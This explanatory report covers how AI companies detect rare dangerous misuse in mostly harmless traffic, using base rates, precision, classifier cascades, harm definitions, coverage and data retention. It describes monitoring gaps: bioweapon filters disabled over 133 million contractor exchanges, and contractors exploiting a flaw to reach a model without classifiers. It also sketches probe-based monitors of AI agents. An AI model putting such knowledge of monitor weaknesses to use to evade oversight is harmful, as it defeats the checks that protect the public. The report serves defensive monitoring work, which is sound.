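# Detecting rare dangerous uses of AI in mostly ordinary traffic

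## Why rare harm is hard to find in ordinary AI traffic

Misuse monitoring is how an AI company checks whether people are using its service for serious harm, such as planning an attack, breaking into computer systems or running a fraud. Detectors (programs that judge text) mark suspicious conversations, which people or slower, more expensive programs then examine. Rare harm is hard to find mainly because nearly everything people type into these services is harmless. A detector that wrongly marks one harmless conversation in a thousand still wrongly marks a huge number every day. It therefore helps to know what harmless traffic looks like.

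### What people use AI for

More than a billion people use ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), and the company regularly publishes data on how they use it, called Signals. Each month a language model sorts a million messages from adult users by topic and purpose, and no person reads them. Work accounted for 32.2% of messages in September 2026, down from 51.6% in July 2024 (Rijo, 2026, *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot*). The largest topic in the same release was practical guidance, meaning how-to advice, tutoring, ideas and questions about health and fitness, at 28.1% of messages (Rijo, 2026, *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*). Writing made up 21.4%, images and other media 8.8%, and help with programming, maths and data 4.6%. In about one message in five, the user was looking something up (Southern,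 2026, *ChatGPT Data*).

Schoolwork makes up a large part of ordinary AI traffic. OpenAI counts more than 460 million prompts a week about classwork and homework at the school-year peak in the United States alone. In the March edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) reported that coursework made up 12% of conversations on its chat service, Claude.ai, in February 2026 and personal use 42%, which leaves a little under half for work. Coursework had fallen from 19% three months earlier, which Anthropic attributed partly to winter holidays. In the June edition, Anthropic (2026) reported that personal use rose from around 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. It also found that the most common outputs were explanations (17% of conversations), documents and reports (15%) and guidance (11%).

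All of that is companies describing their own customers. Outside researchers have also studied chat histories that users handed over themselves, and one such study agrees with the companies in outline. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan for their complete ChatGPT histories and classified the 202,590 conversations in them. Work came to 20.8%, coursework to 19.6%, and personal use to between 55% and 64% depending on the country. The participants were online gig workers, many of them students, so nobody should read these as national figures. (Nor is a person with something to hide likely to sell a researcher their chat history.)

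The company figures are also incomplete. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) leaves out enterprise accounts, Codex (the company's coding agent), and people who refused to let OpenAI train on their data. It acknowledges that it probably underrepresents business and technical use. Method affects the estimates even for large categories. OpenAI's first usage paper put non-work messages at 53% in June 2024, while the current series, which uses the same classifier instructions on a new sample, starts at 48.4% in July 2024. A difference of a few percentage points hardly matters when measuring a common use such as homework, but it is far larger than the entire share of a use that occurs once in a million conversations.

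### Published rates for sensitive use

Figures for sensitive use are scarcer, and they can't be compared directly because some count messages and others count conversations. In OpenAI's 2025 study, only 1.9% of messages concerned relationships or personal reflection, according to ITPro's *OpenAI just revealed what people really use ChatGPT for*. In the donated histories, a cluster of self-reflection and emotional talk made up 5.5% of Brazilian conversations, and no comparable cluster reached the top fifteen in the other three countries. Neither figure measures how often harm occurs, since most such conversations are presumably fine and some help people.

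The closest thing to a published harm rate concerns users who are themselves in danger. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of users active in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that about 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. For possible psychosis or mania, the figures were 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages. The user rates are several times higher than the message rates because one alarming message is enough to count a user who sent fifty ordinary ones. OpenAI warned that at such low rates, small differences in measurement can change the numbers considerably. For example, a classifier that wrongly flags one harmless message in ten thousand would produce a rate of about 0.01% from its errors alone, as high as the message rate reported for psychosis or mania.

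There seems to be no trustworthy public rate for the most serious misuse, such as help with a biological weapon. The usage studies could not provide one as they stand. Signals sorts messages into seven topics, none of which is misuse. If one message in a million were of this kind, a monthly sample of a million would contain one on average, and none in more than a third of months. To protect privacy, OpenAI also adds random noise to the data and suppresses any cell with 100 or fewer requests, so a single message would not show up anyway. A company's count of banned accounts would not provide the rate either, because it depends on how hard the company looked and how much its detectors missed.

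### Four measures and Bayes' rule

The true rate of serious harm is unknown, so this example uses invented numbers. A hypothetical service handles 100 million conversations a day, and 100 of them, or one in a million, are seriously harmful.

Four quantities describe a detector's performance on this service. *Prevalence*, $\pi$, is the share of all conversations that are harmful, which is 0.0001% here. *Recall*, $r$, is the share of harmful conversations that the detector flags. The *false-positive rate*, $f$, is the share of harmless conversations that it flags. *Precision* is the share of flagged conversations that are harmful. A *flag* means only that a conversation needs a closer look and is not a finding of wrongdoing.

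The false-positive rate is the share of harmless conversations that get flagged. People often confuse it with the share of flags that are false. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, one harmless conversation in a thousand gets flagged, but the share of flags that are false could still be one in a thousand or nearly all of them.

The link between the four comes from counting. Out of $N$ conversations, $\pi N$ are harmful and the detector flags $r\pi N$ of those. The other $(1-\pi)N$ are harmless and it flags $f(1-\pi)N$ of them. Precision is the first pile of flags divided by both piles together:

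$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

This is Bayes' rule, the theorem for updating a probability given evidence, with a flag as the evidence. Because $N$ cancels, a service a thousandth of the size with the same prevalence would have the same precision, though it would have only a thousandth as many flags to read.

If the hypothetical service uses a detector with 90% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate, it catches 90 of the 100 harmful conversations but also flags about 100,000 of the 99,999,900 harmless ones. Precision is about 0.09%, so a reviewer would open about 1,100 flagged conversations for each harmful one. At five minutes per conversation, reviewing a single day's flags would take more than a thousand eight-hour shifts.

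For half the flags to be true, there could be only 90 false flags, the same as the number of true ones. That requires a false-positive rate of $f = r\pi/(1-\pi)$, about 0.00009%, or one mistake in about 1.1 million harmless conversations. In the table, recall stays at 90% while the false-positive rate falls.

| False-positive rate | False flags a day | True flags a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
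| 1% | 1,000,000 | 90 | 0.009% |
| 0.1% | 100,000 | 90 | 0.09% |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 90 | 0.9% |
| 0.001% | 1,000 | 90 | 8% |
| 0.0001% | 100 | 90 | 47% |
| 0.00009% | 90 | 90 | 50% |

Raising the detector's recall from 90% to 100% increases precision only from 0.09% to 0.10%, though the ten extra cases it catches may be well worth finding. Cutting the false-positive rate tenfold improves precision almost tenfold. By the odds form of Bayes' rule, the odds that a flagged conversation is harmful equal the odds before the flag multiplied by $r/f$, the recall divided by the false-positive rate. In the example, $r/f$ is 900, so a flag is strong evidence, but it only raises the odds from one in a million to about one in 1,100. Reaching even odds would require a ratio of about a million.

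Two common measures of a detector's quality hide this problem. One is accuracy, the share of all judgements that are correct. The example detector's accuracy is 99.9%, which is lower than the 99.9999% a detector would score by never flagging anything. The other is precision on a test set in which half the examples are harmful. With the same recall and false-positive rate, the example detector scores about 99.9% precision on such a set, only because harmful examples are much more common there than in the live service. A published precision figure therefore means very little unless the prevalence in the test set is reported with it.

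A detector's false-positive rate in real use also depends on which harmless conversations it sees, and many of them resemble misuse. In the donated conversations that Roy Chowdhury and Garimella read in full, one person listed symptoms before asking what a newly prescribed medicine does. Another had paid a large sum to an online seller who then stopped replying. A detector for drug misuse or fraud should flag neither conversation. If its developers tested it only on requests such as recipes and cover letters, they will underestimate its false-positive rate.

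### The base-rate argument in computer security

Stefan Axelsson made this argument for computer security in his 1999 paper *The Base-Rate Fallacy and Its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of judging evidence for something without considering how common that thing is. An intrusion detection system reads a computer network's log records and raises an alarm when it finds signs of a break-in. Axelsson imagined a network that produces a million records a day and suffers two attacks, each leaving about ten records. The prevalence of attack records is then about 20 in a million, or one in 50,000.

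On this network, a detector that caught every attack and had a false-positive rate of one in 100,000 would raise 20 true alarms and about 10 false ones, a precision of two thirds. With a recall of 70%, precision would fall to 58%. Those figures are tolerable, but they depend on Axelsson's assumption of a very low false-positive rate. He concluded that such systems were limited more by their ability to suppress false alarms than by their ability to recognise attacks. Harm on the hypothetical AI service is twenty times rarer than attacks in his example, so the same detector with perfect recall would raise about 1,000 false flags there and 100 true ones, a precision of 9%.

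The point still holds for today's detectors. The formula is only counting, so better detectors can change only the numbers that go into it, and so far they have not changed them enough. Anthropic reported in January 2026 that a new generation of its classifiers against weapons misuse refused about 0.05% of production traffic, which is impressive for a system that has to block requests while people wait. A detector that flagged the same share of the hypothetical service would still produce 50,000 flags a day, and even if all 100 harmful conversations were among them, precision would be 0.2%.

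The cost of handling false alarms has changed a great deal, though. Axelsson worried that human operators would stop believing alarms that are nearly always false, but a language model can now read every flag before any person does. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes an Anthropic system that summarises conversations and groups them by theme. It reports a cost of $48.81 for a run over 100,000 conversations, which is the number of false flags in one day of the example. Judging a hard case carefully costs more than summarising it, perhaps many times more, but the bill would still be small compared with the cost of a thousand reviewers.

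How much a second detector improves precision depends on how much its mistakes overlap with the first one's. In a *cascade*, a detector that uses little compute reads every conversation and passes only the suspicious ones to a detector that uses more. Suppose the second detector also has 90% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate, and its mistakes are independent of the first one's. It keeps 81 of the 90 true flags and only 100 of the 100,000 false ones, so precision rises to 45%. But the false flags come from people like the toxicology student, the crime novelist and the security engineer testing an employer's own systems, whose conversations are likely to look suspicious to the second detector too. If it wrongly flags one in ten of them, 10,000 false flags remain and precision is 0.8%. Multiplying the two detectors' error rates as if they were independent can therefore greatly overestimate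 the cascade's precision.

A flag with 0.09% precision is still useful, because the detector has cut 100 million conversations to 100,000 and kept most of the harmful ones. But such a flag cannot justify action against the person who wrote the conversation.

### Catching, measuring and discovering

Monitoring involves three jobs, and a method that does well at one can be useless for another, so one good detector may not be enough.

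*Catching individual cases* means finding the particular harmful conversations, and the people behind them, in time to act. Detectors can't flag conversations they don't examine, so they have to cover all the traffic. Many false flags are acceptable as long as people or automated systems can check them. In the example, the detector catches 90 cases a day and misses 10.

*Measuring how much harm there is* requires a random sample of conversations, including some that the detectors passed as harmless. The share of conversations flagged is about 0.1%, a thousand times the true rate of harm. Subtracting the expected false flags would help only if the company knew its false-positive rate extremely precisely. If it believes the rate is 0.1% and it is really 0.101%, about 1,000 unexplained flags appear each day, ten times the number of harmful conversations. The flags also give no information about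 the 10 harmful conversations the detectors miss, which are one in ten million of the 99.9 million unflagged conversations. The company can't know that its recall is 90% without checking some of that unflagged traffic. But harm is so rare that a simple random sample would contain very little of it. A team that reads 10,000 random conversations a day would find a harmful one about every hundred days.

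*Discovering harms nobody has defined* is different again, because a detector has no recall for a harm its makers never thought of. The analyst has to look for patterns first and then judge whether they are harmful. Clio was built partly for this. Tamkin and colleagues used it to watch for unforeseen problems around launches and major world events, and to find groups of conversations that Anthropic's existing classifiers wrongly flagged or wrongly passed. They also uncovered a network of automated accounts producing spam to game search engines, which could not be detected from any single conversation. But Clio is poorly suited to catching a lone offender, because it protects privacy by discarding any cluster that comes from too few accounts. It recovered topics with 94% accuracy on about 19,500 synthetic conversations, which is good evidence that it maps broad themes correctly but very little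 evidence about whether it can find one harmful conversation in a million.

Physicists who study rare events distinguish between estimating how often something happens and exploring what it looks like when it does. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) apply this distinction to text produced by language models, and add a task that comes before both, deciding exactly which event to study. They point out that if an event is improbable enough, ordinary sampling will almost certainly estimate its probability as zero, yet deployment is so vast that events nobody saw in testing will still occur. In their experiments, they use a very small model trained on children's stories and estimate, for instance, how often it writes something hard to read. This is far from human misuse, but the statistical problem is the same.

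Auditors have faced this problem for decades, because they sign off a company's accounts without reading every invoice. An auditor decides beforehand how much error would matter, draws a sample in which each item has a known chance of selection, checks those items against receipts and contracts, and calculates an upper limit on the error that could remain in the rest. Many auditors sample by monetary unit, which makes a million-dollar invoice far more likely to be picked than a ten-dollar one, and they correct for the unequal chances when they compute the result. An AI company can use most of this method to measure how common dangerous use is, giving more suspicious conversations a higher chance of selection. But when a conversation is doubtful, its reviewers often have nothing else to check, whereas an auditor can often settle a doubtful entry by writing to the bank.

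Drug-safety surveillance is closer to the job of discovery. A medicine reaches the market after trials on perhaps a few thousand people. If it injures one patient in 10,000, a trial of 3,000 has about a three-in-four chance of seeing no injury at all, and the harm may come to light only once millions are taking the drug. Regulators therefore collect reports of suspected side effects from doctors, patients and manufacturers. Many injuries go unreported, publicity brings in a rush of reports, and nobody knows exactly how many people took the drug, so the reports can't give a usable injury rate. Analysts instead check whether a particular injury is reported with a particular drug more often than the rest of the reports would predict, a pattern they call *disproportionality*. They treat this pattern as a *signal*, meaning a reason to investigate whether the drug caused the injury.

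## Defining the harm, the unit counted and the traffic covered

An auditor begins by writing down which records the conclusion will cover (the population), what counts as one item and what counts as an error. Drug-safety staff begin with a *case definition*, which lists the findings a patient must show before a report counts as, for example, a severe allergic reaction. An AI company has to make the same choices before its figures for prevalence or recall are meaningful. Under a different definition, the hypothetical service's 100 harmful conversations a day could become 30 or 3,000, even if its users typed exactly the same things.

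### A definition two reviewers would apply alike

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) provides a starting list of harms, based on operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It sorts them into seven areas: hacking, propaganda and other influence operations, surveillance, fraud, misuse of biology, work on conventional weapons, and distillation (harvesting a model's answers to train another model). These work well as headings for case studies but not as definitions, because a reviewer who has only the word "surveillance" can't tell a firm watching its own network from a ministry tracking dissidents. A reviewer reading one conversation may also be unable to recognise distillation, because it depends on what someone does with the text after it leaves the service. The list is also incomplete, with no heading for child sexual abuse material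 or for users in danger of harming themselves.

For cyber misuse, Anthropic has published something much closer to a working definition, which it wrote for the classifiers on its model Claude Fable 5. It sorts requests into four categories:

| Category | Examples |
|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing or debugging malware, ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (breaking into a system to find its weaknesses), writing code that exploits a flaw |
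| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find |
| Benign | Fixing known flaws, analysing logs, taking malware apart to see how it works |

The examples make the definition usable. Reviewers who disagree about whether some malware work is harmful can look up that improving malware is prohibited and reverse-engineering it is fine. A further list excludes some neighbouring subjects, such as scams that involve no malware, so that reviewers don't count one case under two headings.

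The high-risk category is harder because the text of a request often doesn't show whether it is harmful. Anthropic's test is who is doing the work and under what authorisation, and an employed tester and an attacker may type the same words. Fable 5's classifiers therefore aim to block the whole category, plus a large fraction of low-risk requests as a safety margin. That may be a reasonable rule for blocking, but a company that counted every blocked request as harmful would get a prevalence figure made up largely of requests from honest security professionals. The reference standard, the judgement against which the company counts a detector's errors, therefore needs a definition separate from the blocking rule.

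Anthropic's categories also shift over time. The high-risk list includes finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find, so a request can drop into the low-risk category when a competitor releases a better model. Measured prevalence would then fall even if nobody's behavior had changed. Analysts can correct for this by numbering each version of the definition and, whenever it changes, judging the same old sample under the old and new versions.

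How harm is defined can determine whether a biology detector appears to work well. Anthropic built its biology classifier to keep novices away from known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. Its September report describes expert researchers redesigning toxins for state-backed programmes, and the classifier let most of that work through, as Anthropic intended. Those passes were correct under the classifier's definition of harm but look like misses under the report's heading of biological misuse. Anthropic does not assert that these scientists meant any harm, and it banned the accounts in the toxin cases for using Claude from regions it doesn't serve.

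Intent is a bad criterion for defining harmful use. Anthropic points out that people who announce a harmful purpose are often the less capable ones, and some researchers don't know what their work is for. Most of the thousands of scientists who worked on biological weapons in the Soviet Biopreparat programme believed they were doing basic or defensive research.

Vaccine-safety researchers have a good way of handling this kind of doubt. The Brighton Collaboration, a network that writes case definitions for side effects of vaccines, grades each case by how certain the evidence makes it, so a reviewer with a thin file doesn't have to choose between yes and no. The hypothetical service could do the same. Its biology definition might read: *the user seeks help to make, strengthen or release a pathogen or toxin that could kill many people, and the help goes beyond a standard textbook*. Some rules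 would go with it:

- A case is *confirmed* if the content fits and the user states a harmful purpose in the conversation.
- It is *probable* if the content fits and the circumstances don't suit a legitimate laboratory, for instance because the user hides which organism the work concerns.
- It is *possible* if the content fits and nothing points either way.
- Requests that the model refused count too, in a separate column.
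- Questions about treatment, diagnosis, history and ordinary coursework don't count.
- Reviewers use the conversation and the account's verified status, and nothing else.

The last rule matters because two careful people will disagree if one of them has looked up the user's employer.

A trial on borderline conversations shows whether the wording of the definition works. Suppose two reviewers separately judge 200 such conversations. Both call 40 harmful, both call 120 harmless, and they split on the other 40. They agree on 80% of all the conversations, but on only half of the 80 that at least one of them called harmful. On a random sample of traffic they would agree almost always, so the trial would reveal little about the wording. Each disagreement should produce a new example or exclusion, and the reviewers should then repeat the trial on fresh conversations.

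The definition of the harm needs very precise wording, because errors in the reference standard can outnumber the real cases of a rare harm, just as a detector's errors can. If reviewers judged all 100 million daily conversations and labelled one in every 100,000 harmless conversations as harmful, they would add 1,000 false cases to the 100 real ones.

### Messages, conversations, accounts and campaigns

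The next choice is what to count. An *exchange* is one user message with the model's reply, and a *campaign* is all the activity that serves one operation, perhaps across many accounts. The numbers in this example are all invented. Suppose the hypothetical service's conversations average five exchanges, each harmful conversation contains two harmful exchanges, and the model refuses half of the harmful requests. Suppose also that the month's 3,000 harmful conversations come from 600 accounts belonging to 120 campaigns.

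| Unit | Period | Total | Harmful | Prevalence per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message | Day | 1 billion | 300 | 0.3 |
| Exchange | Day | 500 million | 200 | 0.4 |
| Conversation | Day | 100 million | 100 | 1 |
| Account | Day | 25 million | 50 | 2 |
| Account | 30 days | 60 million | 600 | 10 |
| Campaign | 30 days | No natural total | 120 | Undefined |

Measured prevalence varies more than thirtyfold for identical behaviour. Campaigns have no prevalence unless someone also groups the innocent accounts into comparable units, so companies report only the number of campaigns.

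Harm is ten times as common among accounts counted by the month as among conversations, but each account gives the detector many more chances to be wrong. The average account here has 50 conversations a month. With a false-positive rate of 0.1% per conversation and independent errors, 4.9% of innocent accounts, or about 2.9 million, would collect at least one flag. Even if the detector also flagged all 600 harmful accounts, precision would be 0.02%, compared with 0.09% for single conversations. An account-level detector therefore has to weigh a month's evidence together instead of relying on a single flag.

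Accounts also don't correspond one-to-one with people. In one of Anthropic's September cases, a single account served more than a dozen customers of a reseller. In another, one group held nine accounts and used eight of them only for ordinary freelance work. That group would add one to a count of harmful accounts but nine to a count of accounts linked to a harmful campaign.

Published enforcement figures use different units too. Anthropic (2026) reported banning 1.45 million accounts from July to December 2025. A separate Anthropic study of cyber misuse drew on 832 accounts banned between March 2025 and March 2026. For child safety, Anthropic counts reports to NCMEC, the US clearing house for reports of child sexual abuse material, and sent 15,079 in the first half of 2026. Dividing one of these figures by another does not give a rate of harm.

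It seems best to use a different unit for each task. Screening works on exchanges or conversations, because a detector must judge activity as it happens, while providers act against accounts. Damage should be counted by campaign, since a single operation may use forty accounts to rob one bank.

### When a review is worth its cost

A definition says what reviewers should look for, but they can't read everything, so the company also needs a rule for when to look. Let $p$ be the probability that a unit is harmful, $c$ the cost of reviewing it, and $L$ the average loss that a review averts when the unit really is harmful. The company pays $c$ whatever the reviewer finds, and the expected saving is $pL$. Review is worthwhile when the saving is larger:

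$$pL > c \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{c}{L}$$

If a review costs $5 and catching a dangerous conversation averts a loss of $500,000, the threshold for review is a 1 in 100,000 chance that the conversation is dangerous. A random conversation on the hypothetical service, at one in a million, is below the threshold, because reviewing it would avert an expected loss of only 50 cents. A flag from the example detector is well above it, because a 0.09% chance of averting $500,000 is worth about $450. Reviewing all of the roughly 100,000 daily flags would cost about $500,000 and avert an expected loss of about $45 million.

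The loss averted is much smaller than the damage a harmful user might do. If a harmful conversation leads to $10 million of damage one time in ten, and review prevents half of that, the loss averted is $500,000. A company that used the full $10 million would set its threshold twenty times too low. Reviews also reduce innocent people's privacy and occasionally lead to wrongful bans. If the company values these harms at another $5 per review, the threshold doubles to 1 in 50,000.

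The answer depends heavily on the assumed loss:

| Loss averted per harmful conversation | Review when the chance exceeds | Result on the hypothetical service |
|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 1 in 1,000 | The average flag, at 1 in 1,100, just misses |
| $500,000 | 1 in 100,000 | Flags are worth reading, random conversations are not |
| $5 million | 1 in 1 million | A random conversation breaks even |
| $50 million | 1 in 10 million | Even the average unflagged conversation breaks even |

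In the last row, people would have to read all 100 million conversations, at $500 million a day. Cheaper review would change the threshold much faster than a better estimate of the loss would. If a language model could judge a conversation for one cent as reliably as a person does for $5, the threshold at a $500,000 loss would fall to 1 in 50 million, and having the model read everything would be worth the cost.

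Estimates of catastrophic harm are hard to believe. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a commentary on the company's August risk report, quotes Anthropic's estimate that a 1% annual chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could imply expected damages upwards of hundreds of billions of dollars, which puts damage from the event itself in the tens of trillions. The probabilities are at least as uncertain as the damage estimate. For novel biological weapons, according to the commentary, Anthropic put the chance that a given threat actor tries at 1% to 10%, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1% to 10%, and the chance of use at 5% to 20% per decade. Multiplying the low ends gives 1 in 200,000 and multiplying the high ends gives 1 in 500, so uncertainty in the probabilities alone could move the review threshold by a factor of 400. thezvi thinks several of these figures are too low.

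Others object to the pricing itself. In *Priceless* (2004), the economist Frank Ackerman and the legal scholar Lisa Heinzerling argued that putting a dollar value on lives and health misrepresents what people care about and lets analysts hide moral choices inside technical ones. In 2009, the economist Martin Weitzman made a more mathematical objection, about climate change. If the probability of outcomes doesn't fall fast enough as they get worse, the expected loss can grow without limit, and the result then depends almost entirely on where the analyst caps it.

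These objections are strong against using the rule to calculate one correct threshold for bioweapons, but weaker against using it in reverse, to work out the value that an existing threshold implies for averting a harm. A company that declines to spend $5 on a conversation with a 1 in 1,000 chance of serious harm is acting as if averting that harm were worth less than $5,000. That may be right for a petty scam, but almost nobody would defend it for help with a pandemic pathogen, whatever they think of pricing lives. The calculation can therefore show that a threshold is bad even if people don't agree on what the threshold should be.

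### Coverage

Everything so far assumes that the detector sees the conversation. *Coverage* is the share of traffic that the monitoring system sees at all, and it multiplies the detector's recall:

$$\text{total recall} = \text{coverage} \times \text{detector's recall}$$

If a detector covers 80% of harmful conversations and has 90% recall on those, total recall is 72%. Of the hypothetical service's 100 harmful conversations, 20 never reach the detector, and it misses 8 of the other 80. A perfect detector would raise total recall only to 80%.

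The formula holds only if harmful conversations are equally common in monitored and unmonitored traffic. If the unmonitored 20% contained half of the harmful conversations, total recall would be 45%. That 20% might well contain more than its share, because people who keep getting blocked look for another way in, or it might contain less, if it comes from hospitals and banks that the company has vetted. The formula should therefore use the share of *harmful* traffic that is monitored. Nobody can measure that share directly, but reporting coverage separately for each route into the service is a workable substitute.

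Some gaps in coverage are deliberate. Anthropic manually vets certain users' organisations and security practices, then lets them use models without the usual blocking classifiers on model output. Accidental gaps are worse because no other safeguard replaces the detector.

### The 133-million-exchange gap

Anthropic disclosed an accidental gap of this kind on 14 August 2026, in its *Risk Report* (2026). In May 2025 it first released models with classifiers that block help with biological weapons. From then until April 2026, those classifiers did not run on any traffic from its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges over that period. The fullest account is The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026).

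The cause was a software flag meant only for internal use. It turned off both blocking and logging, so reviewers received no record of suspicious conversations. thezvi, who also read the report, gives the same scale and cause. Most of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, but Anthropic conceded that many vendors' checks could not have stopped even the less capable attackers it worries about.

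After finding the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read every human message from the period and flag harmful biological content. It flagged 1,197 transcripts. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them on the same platforms, and another 378 came from exercises in which contractors attack a model to test it. Staff read the remaining 62 and 30 randomly chosen exercise transcripts. They found a handful of conversations with possible dual use and no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic judged it very unlikely that the gap had raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

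That is decent evidence, though it depends on Sonnet 5's recall, which can be measured only by checking the transcripts it cleared. At the hypothetical service's rate of 0.4 harmful exchanges per million, 133 million exchanges would contain about 53. Contractors doing assigned tasks may well have harmful exchanges less often than the public, so a finding of zero is believable.

The consequences for Anthropic's risk assessment were larger. Its February 2026 report had not considered the feedback platforms as a source of risk. The company has now changed its February rating from "very low" to "low". rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) places this revision in the category of known, non-novel weapons. Anthropic also wrote that the discovery made other, similar problems more likely. In April 2026, an outside tip led the company to a second problem on the same platforms. Contractors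 had exploited a flaw to get a key to its models, and for about two weeks the key gave access to Mythos Preview, one of its most capable models, with no blocking biology classifiers. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it. thezvi complains that such mistakes last so long and happen at such scale.

An average coverage figure would not have revealed the main gap. The 133 million exchanges over eleven months average about 400,000 a day. That is 0.08% of the hypothetical service's 500 million daily exchanges, and losing coverage of it would lower total recall only from 90% to 89.93%. The gap mattered because it was in a place with weak vetting and unrestricted conversation. Flag counts would not have revealed it either, because a route with no detector produces no flags and so appears free of harmful use.

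Auditors test completeness by checking records against a list that somebody else keeps. For example, they check that every delivery in the warehouse's records has an invoice. An AI company can similarly compare the exchanges its servers processed with the verdicts its detectors recorded, separately for each route, and investigate any difference. It can also send harmless test conversations designed to trigger a flag down every route each day and confirm that the flags arrive. It should have separate switches for blocking and logging, since a good reason to turn off blocking is rarely a reason to turn off logging.

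### Retention and privacy

A company can delete a conversation as soon as a detector has judged it. Many business customers want this arrangement, which is called *zero data retention*. But the most sophisticated misuse can spread over many sessions and accounts, each of which looks ordinary, so Anthropic began keeping conversations for 30 days with Claude Fable 5, as it explains in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Anthropic says that the rule had nothing to do with training and that it has never trained on business customers' data without permission.

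Customers mostly accepted the security argument, but the rule still caused them problems, especially in regulated industries. They had to notify their own clients and rewrite contracts when they added a company that stores their data. Strict rules also limit who may read some of the material, such as privileged legal documents and drug-safety reports, so even a careful reviewer at Anthropic was often unacceptable.

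Enterprise Frontier Safeguards is Anthropic's attempt at a compromise. The customer stores the conversations in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys and access rules. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of that traffic for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and for signs of stolen passwords or keys. Any flags go to the customer's staff to investigate, so no Anthropic employee has to read the conversations. Anthropic doesn't charge for the system, but the cloud provider bills for storage. The system entered public beta in November 2026, according to *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026). The Stack reported that OpenAI had introduced a similar policy the month before Anthropic announced its own.

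The design works well when a bank employee goes rogue or a criminal steals the bank's key, because the bank wants to catch that person as much as Anthropic does. It works much less well when the customer is dishonest, since the flag goes to the organisation that is misbehaving. It also makes the detectors harder to evaluate, because Anthropic depends on its customers to learn which flags were right and to check any unflagged conversations. Anthropic therefore has to rely more on vetting customers at the start.

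Rules also differ between Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all sell access to Claude through their clouds. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), which gives vetted security professionals fewer blocks, normally requires data retention and human review of flags. On Google's agent platform, customers must switch on data sharing with Anthropic for every model and location they use. Amazon's Bedrock doesn't yet support human review of flags, so the programme is open there only to organisations that already have an exemption from retention. As a result, some of the customers with the most freedom to do offensive security work currently leave no stored conversations for Anthropic to analyse, and the company relies on having checked who they are.

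Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it privately, where no provider sees the traffic. Such models are no longer weak. SecurityBrief UK quotes a practitioner who says that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 reportedly matches Anthropic's Mythos at detecting software vulnerabilities. Anthropic found one weapons developer using a self-hosted model alongside Claude. A company can therefore have excellent recall on its own service but still miss most AI misuse worldwide. If half of the world's harmful use ran on private machines, 90% recall everywhere else would catch 45% of the total.

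How much to log is disputed. The best argument for keeping more is that Anthropic could investigate the eleven months of its own gap only because the transcripts still existed. A strict 30-day limit would have left it one month to examine. Stored conversations also let a company apply a new definition to old traffic and look for harms that its detectors missed. But 30 days of the hypothetical service's traffic contains 3 billion conversations, of which 3,000 are harmful. The rest include people's medical worries and business plans, which a thief might steal, a court might demand or a curious employee might read. People who know this may stop asking for help they need, and some will move to models that nobody monitors, which lowers coverage.

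The cost rule roughly shows where the disagreement lies. If keeping a conversation for 30 days harms its author by one cent on average, the service's daily traffic carries a privacy cost of $1 million. At $500,000 per harmful conversation stopped, retention offsets that cost if it catches two more of the 100 harmful conversations each day. If the average harm is a dollar, it would have to catch 200 more, which is impossible. Nobody has a reliable figure for that harm, and it surely differs between a request for a recipe and a confession to a lawyer's assistant. That favours short retention for most traffic and longer retention for flagged conversations, conversations with the most capable models, and a small random sample of the rest. The sample, kept under tight access, would let the company find out what its detectors miss.

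## Screening every conversation at low cost

Having a language model judge every conversation on the hypothetical service, at one cent each, would cost $1 million a day, nearly all of it spent on conversations about things like recipes, homework and cover letters. Companies build cascades so that a much cheaper detector can clear most of these conversations first. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the same approach to monitoring the company's own AI agents, starting with probes, followed by a reviewing model and then an agent that investigates.

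### How a cascade works

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, define the cascade that Google DeepMind tested for catching requests for help with cyberattacks. The cheap detector is a *probe*, a small classifier that reads the monitored model's activations, meaning the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. The probe gives each input $S$ a score $f_p(S)$. The expensive detector is a *prompted classifier*, a language model with instructions to judge whether the input is harmful, and its verdict is $f_{LM}(S)$. Two thresholds, $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$, determine which detector decides:

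$$f_{cc}(S,\tau_1,\tau_2)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } f_p(S)\le\tau_1\\ f_{LM}(S) & \text{if } \tau_1<f_p(S)<\tau_2\\ 1 & \text{if } f_p(S)\ge\tau_2\end{cases}$$

The cascade clears the input (0) if the probe's score is very low and flags it (1) if the score is very high. For scores in between, it uses the language model's verdict.

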